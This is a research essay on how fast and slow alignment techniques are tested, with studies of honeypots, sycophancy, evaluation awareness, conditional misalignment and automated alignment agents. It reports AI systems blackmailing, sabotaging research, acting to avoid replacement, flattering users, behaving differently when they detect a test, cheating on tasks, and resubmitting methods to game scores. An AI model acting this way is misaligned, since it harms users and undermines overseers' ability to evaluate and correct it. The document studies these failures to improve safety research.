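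The team used supervised fine-tuning for most of its experiments on training data because it is "easier to iterate with". The team describes trying many versions of a dataset as one of the most important parts of the work. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects, so the quick experiments seem to have been a reasonable guide to the slower ones.

The team measured progress with honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Three sets gave Claude the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

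The team first tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the team fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15%.

The team then generated new responses with added instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to work openly within established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant in the new transcripts still resisted, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data, to 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

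Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment in Anthropic's held-out automated audits, which cover a wider range of bad behaviour than the honeypots. A lab that looked only at the honeypots would have considered the problem almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Training on conversations that looked quite unlike the test gave a better result. In them, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get round a safety rule to reach a reasonable goal. The assistant takes no action itself and only gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced the honeypot rate to about 1%, matching a dataset 28 times larger. The resulting model also did best overall on an older version of the automated audit.

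The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing the data, Claude reread each response alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, the honeypot rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. A team that tried the idea once, with unedited responses, might well have abandoned it.

### Changing the base model as well

Kutasov and colleagues also tried synthetic document training, which is close to alignment pretraining but starts from a finished base model. They trained the base model on machine-written articles and discussions about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate was 65% without the documents and 19% with them. The starting rate was higher than in the earlier experiments because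 these models had little other safety training. The rate kept falling as they added more documents, up to the 350 million tokens they tested.

A quick result like this could disappear in later training. To check, the team prepared four versions of a small Claude model in different ways, then trained each with reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make it less harmful. The versions that had trained on the documents kept their advantage. But that reinforcement learning was itself safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would survive weeks of training on programming. Production models provide some evidence on this, since Anthropic has used these methods in every one from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and reports improvements.

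Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training tasks are scored. A model that learns to cheat in this way can begin to misbehave more generally. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that synthetic documents do not protect against this spread. The tests were automated audits and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system.

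### What the blackmail case shows about speed

Fast iteration led Anthropic to both the worse method and the better one. With only two to four rounds a year, the team might have stopped at the test-like scenarios and would have had little chance to discover how much the final rewriting mattered. But speed was not enough to identify the better method, because the largest test-like dataset and the advice conversations tied at about 1% on the honeypots, and only the broader audit showed a difference between them.

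Despite that audit, Anthropic used the worse method on two production models, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training.

The honeypots are also not a fully independent test. Anthropic now treats them as held-out because its newer training data doesn't resemble them. But Kutasov and colleagues describe their standard process as repeatedly trying solutions until they generalise well to a held-out test. Each time a team chooses between datasets by their honeypot scores, it tunes its method to the honeypots a little, even if no honeypot appears in the training data. The advice conversations did well on the separate audit, which suggests that this tuning was slight.

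### Why OpenAI released a flattering model

OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

The update combined several changes to post-training, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the flattery worse.

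The model did well on two quick checks, OpenAI's standard sets of test questions and an A/B test. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for flattery. It gave the favourable test results more weight than a few testers' impressions.

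The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured some of the same things that the training rewarded, including thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would pass it. OpenAI also admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer test might have shown that users tire of flattery, or that it harms them.

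A wish to please customers, rather than speed, could also explain why OpenAI released a model they seemed to like. Speed also limited the damage. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It could do this because the earlier model still existed and users had noticed the problem.

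Afterwards OpenAI added tests for flattery and promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. Until then, the safety tests that could stop a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users. The new tests will catch the same mistake next time, but OpenAI acknowledges its tests can't predict every problem.

### Models that recognise a test

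Even a well-designed held-out evaluation is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in use. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

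In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. Models are also doing more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to check whether they have recognised a test. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

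There is evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they consider whether they are in a test, though they may also behave as they otherwise would. Alexa Pan, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than Sonnet 4 did, which seems to have improved its results. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also reports that models' awareness of evaluations has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

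Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. The model then mentioned tests less and in some cases misbehaved more, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its good results were not due only to recognising tests. Anthropic also found that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios grew stronger during training. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two models that Anthropic trained on honeypot-like scenarios, which may have made it better at spotting honeypots as well as resisting them.

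A small experiment on a newer model found a larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 had also cheated far less than other models on most tasks in a similar set, and peralice at first thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem. But the model exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task, and it seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as Claude Opus 5.5. peralice calls the results tentative, and tested the added line on only one task.

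Labs measure how often models recognise tests more thoroughly than they measure how this recognition affects behaviour. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

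Models recognising tests is a particular problem for quick loops. If a training change makes a model better at recognising tests and behaving well in them, its score goes up and the team keeps the change. The improvement belongs to t in the earlier sum, but a held-out test won't show this if the model recognises that test too.

### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

A model can also pass a test without recognising it, because the test doesn't include whatever triggers the bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three quick remedies for emergent misalignment. A developer can mix the narrow bad examples that cause it with good ones, train on good examples afterwards, or add a prompt during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. The last remedy, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the model from learning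 that it is the kind of assistant that misbehaves.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other 80% of the recipes were harmless. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

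The researchers then tuned models on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and examples of insecure code, and asked them general questions unrelated to programming. Asking for the answers as Python code made a large difference.

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
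| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversations also passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the code. After inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt could trigger bad behaviour, and so could harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training production models. Its version is probably safer than most of those in the experiments, because training on the model's own outputs, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem without eliminating it.

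Dubiński and colleagues think the remedies may still be worth using, since they reduce bad behaviour even when a trigger is present. But a team that iterated against the standard questions would have seen a rate of bad behaviour near zero and stopped looking. The researchers found the triggers because they had made the bad data and knew what to look for. A lab that doesn't know which of its examples are bad would have to guess what the triggers are.

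Good training data can cause a similar problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models on well-behaved examples about subjects such as privacy. All four became worse on tests in the same subject. For instance, one small Llama model misbehaved in 31.2% of the privacy tests after training on privacy examples. Results on broad alignment tests changed little, so a team relying on those tests would probably miss the problem.

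### When trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more general case against relying on trial and error. He argues that if developers can see what is wrong with an AI system and keep fixing it, people will probably survive the arrival of very powerful AI. In his view, most of the danger therefore lies in cases where this process fails, so researchers should concentrate on those.

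Two cases where trial and error fails were already familiar. AI might improve so suddenly that developers have to get the design right first time, or a model might behave well in order to deceive them. Wentworth adds some less dramatic cases. Developers may not know what to look for, or the harm may take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test would have revealed its effects on people over decades. Some goals are also hard to measure, so although trial and error can show how to persuade a voter, it can't show how to help the voter decide well.

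Wentworth's main concern is that training can hide problems. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thinks RLHF works the same way, because people reward answers that look good to them. RLHF fixes the faults they notice and favours the ones they overlook. He therefore calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods.

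Anthropic's test-like scenarios fit this description well, since they removed the warning sign and left much of the misbehaviour. But Anthropic discovered this with another test and found a better method, and Wentworth expects this process of finding and fixing problems to fail when it matters most. The case supports his account of how problems get hidden more than his pessimism about finding them.

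A commenter on the essay objected that iteration can partly work. A technique such as RLHF solves some problems and hides others, and it could determine whether alignment succeeds if the overall problem is only moderately hard. Wentworth replied that companies will fix whatever their customers and engineers can see, with or without help from alignment researchers, so research on RLHF adds little. The GPT-4o episode is a good example. If he is right, commercial pressure already leads companies to iterate quickly on visible faults, and safety researchers are more useful working on other problems. He also said that relying on iteration to align human-level AI would fail "with probability close to 1". The commenter pointed out that Paul Christiano, whose argument about measurement Wentworth quotes at length, considers the problem much less severe.

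### Slow techniques face the same tests

None of this shows that slow techniques are better. Labs test changes to pretraining with the same honeypots, audits and question sets they use for changes to post-training. A model that recognises tests will do so however its developers trained it. Conditional misalignment may affect pretraining too, because any bad examples in the pretraining text are mixed with far more harmless text, much like the poisonous recipes.

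A team that runs fewer rounds of testing has fewer chances to select changes that only improve test results. But a slow technique can still overfit its test in a single round. For example, the weapons filter that did best on Anthropic's synthetic documents failed on real ones.

Avoiding experiments altogether would probably be worse. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a reply to Wentworth, argues that any long chain of reasoning about the real world accumulates errors, and that the conclusion eventually becomes worthless without evidence to correct them. On this view, researchers should try to turn hard problems into ones they can test.

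Data filtering has a partial advantage here. Researchers can test whether fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge. This measures what the model is able to do, so the result depends less on whether the model behaves well just for the test. There is no equally direct way to check for honesty or restraint.

For those qualities, quick techniques let a lab correct its mistakes sooner. By the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had replaced its training on test-like scenarios, whereas a mistake in the pretraining data would have stayed in every model built on that base. A lab can also use some of the time it saves to run more varied tests, which cost little compared with a pretraining run.

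## What could make early experiments cheaper?

A team that changes the pretraining text normally has to wait for a full pretraining run, and then for post-training, to see how the finished model behaves. It can learn something sooner by making the change later in training, testing it on small models, or trying to predict its effect from the text alone. These shortcuts use much less computing, but they are useful only if their results also hold for a full run.

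### Moving the change to midtraining

The best-tested way to make early experiments cheaper is to run them in midtraining, the last part of base-model training. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI worked nearly as well when added at that stage as when added throughout base-model training. Anthropic already trains its production models on similar documents.

Li and colleagues developed a version called model spec midtraining, which teaches a base model the contents of a written spec before fine-tuning. They did this because fine-tuning examples show a model what to do but often not why. For example, a model trained on conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie could generalise to liking affordable things, to liking American things, or to nothing beyond cheese. The team trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on machine-written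 documents that attributed the preference to affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed it to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The first came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

The team then used the method on the test in which a company's email agent learns it may be replaced. The documents discussed a spec on self-preservation, which explained, for example, how fear of shutdown can distort judgement. After midtraining and fine-tuning, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced the rate nearly as much.

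One scaling experiment used 41 million tokens of midtraining documents. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take roughly six hours on a single H100. With midtraining, the team also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same rate of misbehaviour. But this advantage can disappear. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included written reasoning, one model's rate of misbehaviour fell close to zero without any midtraining, so the test was too easy to show whether midtraining still helped.

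Each round needs so little computing that Li and colleagues could compare whole specs. They started from five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed sub-rules of the same total length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. With the rules alone, one model misused its own safety policy to justify harm in 20% of cases. Sub-rules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. Anthropic had argued for explaining its constitution largely on philosophical grounds, and experimental evidence like this would have been hard to get with slow experiments.

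*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), by an outside team, found the method more fragile. The team invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by picking the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) instead showed a clerk choosing the cheapest crew against the charter, the figure fell to 13%. Both versions of the model talked about the charter in much the same way, so a test based on conversation would have missed the change.

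The model also learned rules less reliably from the documents than from examples. When fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven clauses, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. The effect weakened further when the documents only described those two clauses, without worked examples.

Baines and colleagues also repeated the experiments by Li and colleagues. The email-agent result held up. Reversing 2% of the fine-tuning examples raised misbehaviour from 6% to 31%, but without midtraining it reached 65%. The cheese result was less consistent. To check that the documents and the cheese conversations did more together than separately, the team calculated:

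T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese)

Here T is how strongly a model shows the value in question, and a positive result means the two kinds of training reinforce each other. Across six models and two values, the result was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five.

### OpenAI's less encouraging result

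OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the documents written by Tice and colleagues on a production-style model about the size of o4-mini. One copy of the base model trained on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AIs make aligned choices. A second copy trained on the same number of documents in which AIs make misaligned choices, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

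On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On seven tests of conversation, which included real ChatGPT exchanges likely to provoke deception, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five, and the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set, perhaps because training on any documents about alignment made the subject more prominent. The three models' average scores on tests of agents did not differ significantly. Outside the multiple-choice questions, additional reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did.

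OpenAI describes these negative results as early and lists several limitations. It tried only one kind of document at one point in training, did not mix in other text, and may have used too few tokens. It also did not check whether the documents made models better at recognising when they are being tested.

Documents seem to work mainly when later training reinforces what they teach, which would reconcile these findings. Li and colleagues followed their documents with fine-tuning that demonstrated the same values, and the documents did much less without it. OpenAI followed its documents with training on unrelated skills. In Anthropic's experiments on blackmail, the benefit of synthetic documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. If documents do depend on later training, a team still has to pay for post-training, now the larger expense, before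 it can judge a midtraining change.

Midtraining is also an unreliable guide to what the same documents would do in pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added documents about compassion, notes that midtraining could overstate their effect, because a model may give extra weight to whatever it learned last, or understate it, because mixing the documents in from the start might work better. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, misaligned examples had opposite effects on the finished model depending on when in training they appeared. Midtraining is therefore more promising as a technique to adopt than as a way to predict the results of pretraining.

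OpenAI's researchers said they chose midtraining because changes at that stage are "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions and therefore more likely to be adopted". This is unusually direct support for the idea that ease of testing affects adoption, although "derisk" covers the danger of spoiling a run as well as the time it takes. OpenAI also has a team working on earlier stages of training. Its undated job advertisement, *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, lists the team's aims as detecting when unsafe behaviour first emerges during training, giving base models safer tendencies, and designing architectures that make capabilities easier to control. The person hired would also work on reducing risk "without waiting for full-scale training runs". The advertisement shows what OpenAI wants to do, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has adopted any of these techniques.

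### Many small runs

Developers already use small runs to choose pretraining data for capability. For example, Marin, an open project that builds language models, sorted text from 152 open datasets into 40 topics and five quality levels, which gave 200 groups (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). The team then trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the groups. It fitted a regression to the results to predict a model's benchmark scores from its mixture, and used those predictions to choose the mixture for its large run.

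A safety team could first test filters or added documents on small models, provided that small models respond to them as large ones do. They usually do when the outcome measured is capability. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the choice of training data generally affected small and large models alike, even when the large ones used 175 times more compute. Much smaller models sometimes failed to predict the effects on large ones.

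This is a problem for anyone who wants to run many experiments. A thousand runs at 1/175 of the full cost would cost nearly six times as much as the full run. To afford a thousand runs, a team has to use much smaller models, where the predictions are less reliable. Tice and colleagues trained their models with less than 1/4,000 of the computing used for GPT-4.5, well outside the range in that study.

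*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to test how well small models predict which data recipes work best for large ones. With ordinary settings, the correlation between the recipes' rankings on small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75 means that about 22% of recipe pairs are in the wrong order on the small models. Training the small models with a much lower learning rate, so that each step changed them less, brought their rankings closer to the large models' on nearly every measure.

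### Can safety be extrapolated like loss?

Loss is unusually easy to extrapolate because it falls smoothly as computing increases. Researchers often fit a curve of the form:

L(C) = L∞ + aC⁻ᵇ

C is the amount of computing used, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, and a and b come from fitting the curve to small runs. Safety measures can break this pattern in at least two ways.

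An effect may not appear in small models. Baines and colleagues midtrained a 4-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, up to 50 million tokens, and none changed its behaviour. The same method steered models with 12 billion or more parameters.

The trend may also change direction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used midtraining to limit how far bad behaviour learned in later training spreads, and found that adding more midtraining documents did not steadily improve the result. Extrapolating from the first few points would have given the wrong amount to use.

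Knowledge removal is probably the easiest safety property to extrapolate to larger models, because loss on the removed subject shows the effect even in small ones, as it did for Rathi and Radford. A similar continuous measure for behaviour might be the probability a model assigns to a harmful action, even when it chooses a harmless one. But that probability depends on post-training and on whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and a small base model reproduces neither. A team studying behaviour would at least need to test several model sizes and check that the effect changes steadily with size.

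### Predicting effects from the data

Predicting what data will do without training on it would be cheaper still. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, built from fine-tuning experiments on 17 models and 32 datasets. Each of its more than 5,000 questions asks whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a fault such as flattery or deception.

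Leading AI models did poorly when asked directly, and some did no better than chance. The team got better results by splitting the problem into four parts:

p = σ(w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b + c)

Here p is the forecast probability, and σ is the function RLHF uses to turn scores into probabilities. α is how often the fault appeared in earlier experiments, and b is how often the model already shows it. To get γ, an AI auditor reads a sample of the dataset, and a model then rates how consistently the dataset pushes towards the fault. B is the highest such rating for any fault. The weights and the constant c come from experiments on weaker models.

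Given a random case where the fault appeared and another where it didn't, this forecaster gives the first a higher probability 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models and datasets in the test were all new to it. The improvement in accuracy is more modest. The forecaster's average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting 22%, which is roughly how often the fault appeared in the test cases.

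Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to find and remove suspect examples from an ordinary set of conversations. On multiple-choice tests, the four models trained on the remaining data behaved at least as well as those trained on data cleaned in other ways. In longer automated audits of one of the models, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data.

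The greater limitation for early techniques is that every experiment in the benchmark involved supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples. Such experiments are quick to run, so forecasting their results saves little. Forecasting would save far more in pretraining, but nobody has shown that the method works there. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting from partly trained models, which would at least let a lab stop a bad run early.

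Influence methods start from a trained model and estimate which examples caused its behaviour. If a training example z counted slightly more, by an amount ε, a measured behaviour m would change by approximately:

−ε ∇m · H⁻¹∇L(z)

∇L(z) describes how the example's loss changes as each parameter changes, and ∇m does the same for the behaviour. H describes how the slope of the total training loss changes as the parameters change, and researchers have to approximate it for a large model. They can then use one trained model to estimate the effects of millions of possible deletions. But the formula assumes a small change, whereas a filter may remove a tenth of the data at once. A lab also needs a trained model before it can begin, so the method is more useful for improving the next training run than for avoiding the first. *Small-to-Large Generalization* found that small models can be used in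 place of larger ones for this kind of analysis too, at least for image models and up to a certain difference in size.

Other tools examine how a model internally represents its training data. Chen and colleagues describe one project that uses probes and sparse autoencoders to find out what a model would learn from preference data, and another that feeds a summary of the data's representations into a base model to see whether its behaviour changes. Both need access to the model's internals, which a lab has for its own models.

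Some problems are not visible in the data. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher through unrelated text. In one earlier experiment, a student came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that liked owls. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread even when the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored the tokens. Changing the data affected how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined where it appeared most strongly. Inspecting the data therefore also means checking which models wrote or scored it, especially now that some labs train a final model to imitate several specialist models.

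### Cheaper and shared computing

Pretraining is becoming more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, which implies about a 44-fold reduction overall. The runs were tiny, equivalent to about eight hours on one H100, and Patel and Han think better data may matter less for large models.

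The startup Magic reports large savings at a much bigger scale. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), it says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model for about $500,000, measured by how well each model predicted unseen code, research papers and mathematics. A $4 million run then beat every openly available base model. Magic estimates that this result would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's methods. The company also found that many changes that improve tiny models don't help big ones, so cheaper large runs would also be valuable for testing changes.

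Greater efficiency may not let safety teams run many more experiments, though. Labs usually spend such savings on stronger models, and Magic says it intends to keep scaling up. Cheaper pretraining also doesn't reduce the cost of reinforcement learning. If the SemiAnalysis shares for late 2026 (7 for pretraining and 55 for post-training) are a crude guide to the cost of one pass, a tenfold cut in pretraining costs would make a full test only about 10% cheaper.

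One way to avoid repeating post-training is to graft a change onto a finished model. Baines and colleagues trained a base model on their documents, calculated how much each parameter had changed, and added the same changes to the public assistant built from that base:

new assistant = old assistant + (midtrained base − original base)

This gave them a reasoning assistant they didn't have to train, but it was an imperfect substitute. In an experiment that taught models an invented programming language, the grafted model at first solved none of the problems and rarely used the new rules, while models trained in the usual order often did. A team that relied on grafts might underestimate the effect of its documents.

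Sharing helps researchers outside the labs more than efficiency does. Tice and colleagues trained their models on Isambard-AI, a public British supercomputer, and then released them, so other groups can test new fine-tuning on them without paying for pretraining. Released models also let others check results. Li and colleagues had published a chart suggesting that their method held up well against conflicting examples. The chart started at a misbehaviour rate of about 50%, which left little room for the rate to get worse. When Baines and colleagues tested the released model, they found a rate of about 3% at that same starting point. They still had to rebuild the training code and the conflicting examples, which Li and colleagues had not released.

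Public machines can't supply a frontier-sized run, but they can produce the outside evidence that might persuade a lab to pay for one.

### AI systems that run the experiments

AI agents can now do much of the work of an experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in which a weak model has to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measures how much of the strong model's potential the training recovers:

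score = (result with weak supervision − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on programming (0.47).

Agents have since worked on safety training more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, teams of agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $150 for the researchers. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced fine-tuning data for an early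 version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version, fine-tuned on about 2,400 examples, scored 65% in audits for the ten faults. The released model, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. The study did not test whether the gains would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

AI agents could help slow techniques as well as quick ones, because they can build filters, write documents and run the small experiments that precede a large one. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones automated researchers could find by training on different data and comparing the results. Labs have a strong commercial reason to automate that work, and safety teams could use the same tools to test their own data changes.

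AI agents save labour, but labour is a small part of a slow experiment. Suppose agents do the human part of each round ten times faster. A quick round with 10 hours of work and a 30-minute run would shrink from 10.5 hours to 1.5, so a team could do seven times as many. A slow round with 30 days of work and a 120-day run would shrink from 150 days to 123. Automation would make the ratio between the two iteration speeds nearly six times larger.

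The published successes all used short training runs, about 30 minutes in the study of ten faults and under two hours in the earlier one. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it chose its problem because a single objective score made it unusually suitable for automation. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production tools, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. According to the study of ten faults, some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and progress on them could fall behind progress on capabilities.

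According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, but alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and then judge how much the results mean. The paper argues that agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment a lab might deploy a dangerous model first.

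Some of the agents' known mistakes came from having too many attempts. In the study of ten faults, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The monitors could detect this because they had the agents' code and reasoning. A misleading test is harder to catch, and Anthropic expects that evaluating results could replace generating ideas as the main constraint on alignment research.

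For techniques that are slow to test, agents might help most by choosing which experiments are worth running for a long time. One proposal in the study of ten faults is to train models to predict whether a method will work. Another is to find short measurements that reliably predict long-term results. Both would need records of slow experiments to learn from, and so far there are few.

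## Which rules and outside pressures could reward slower methods?

Cheaper experiments make safety techniques for pretraining less expensive to develop, but a lab also needs a reason to use them. Outsiders can provide that reason by requiring a safeguard, auditing it, or making it a condition of training a stronger model. By December 2026, several such pressures existed or were under discussion, and their legal force varied widely.

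| Pressure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Reduce serious risks by any suitable method |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Filtering training data is one listed option |
| White House accord | Promise by six companies | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training |
| Embedded evaluators | Agreements between labs and evaluators | Unclear |
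| Limits on pretraining loss | Proposal | No stronger base models until oversight improves |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act obliges companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

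The Act leaves the choice of safety techniques open. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of that chapter, which the European Commission says concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

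Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead with it. If the risks are too high, they must reduce them with measures that can apply at any stage of the model's life. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and the law firm BCLP both note that the Code lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example. Other examples include changing the model's behaviour, giving people access in stages, and offering safety tools to companies that build on the model.

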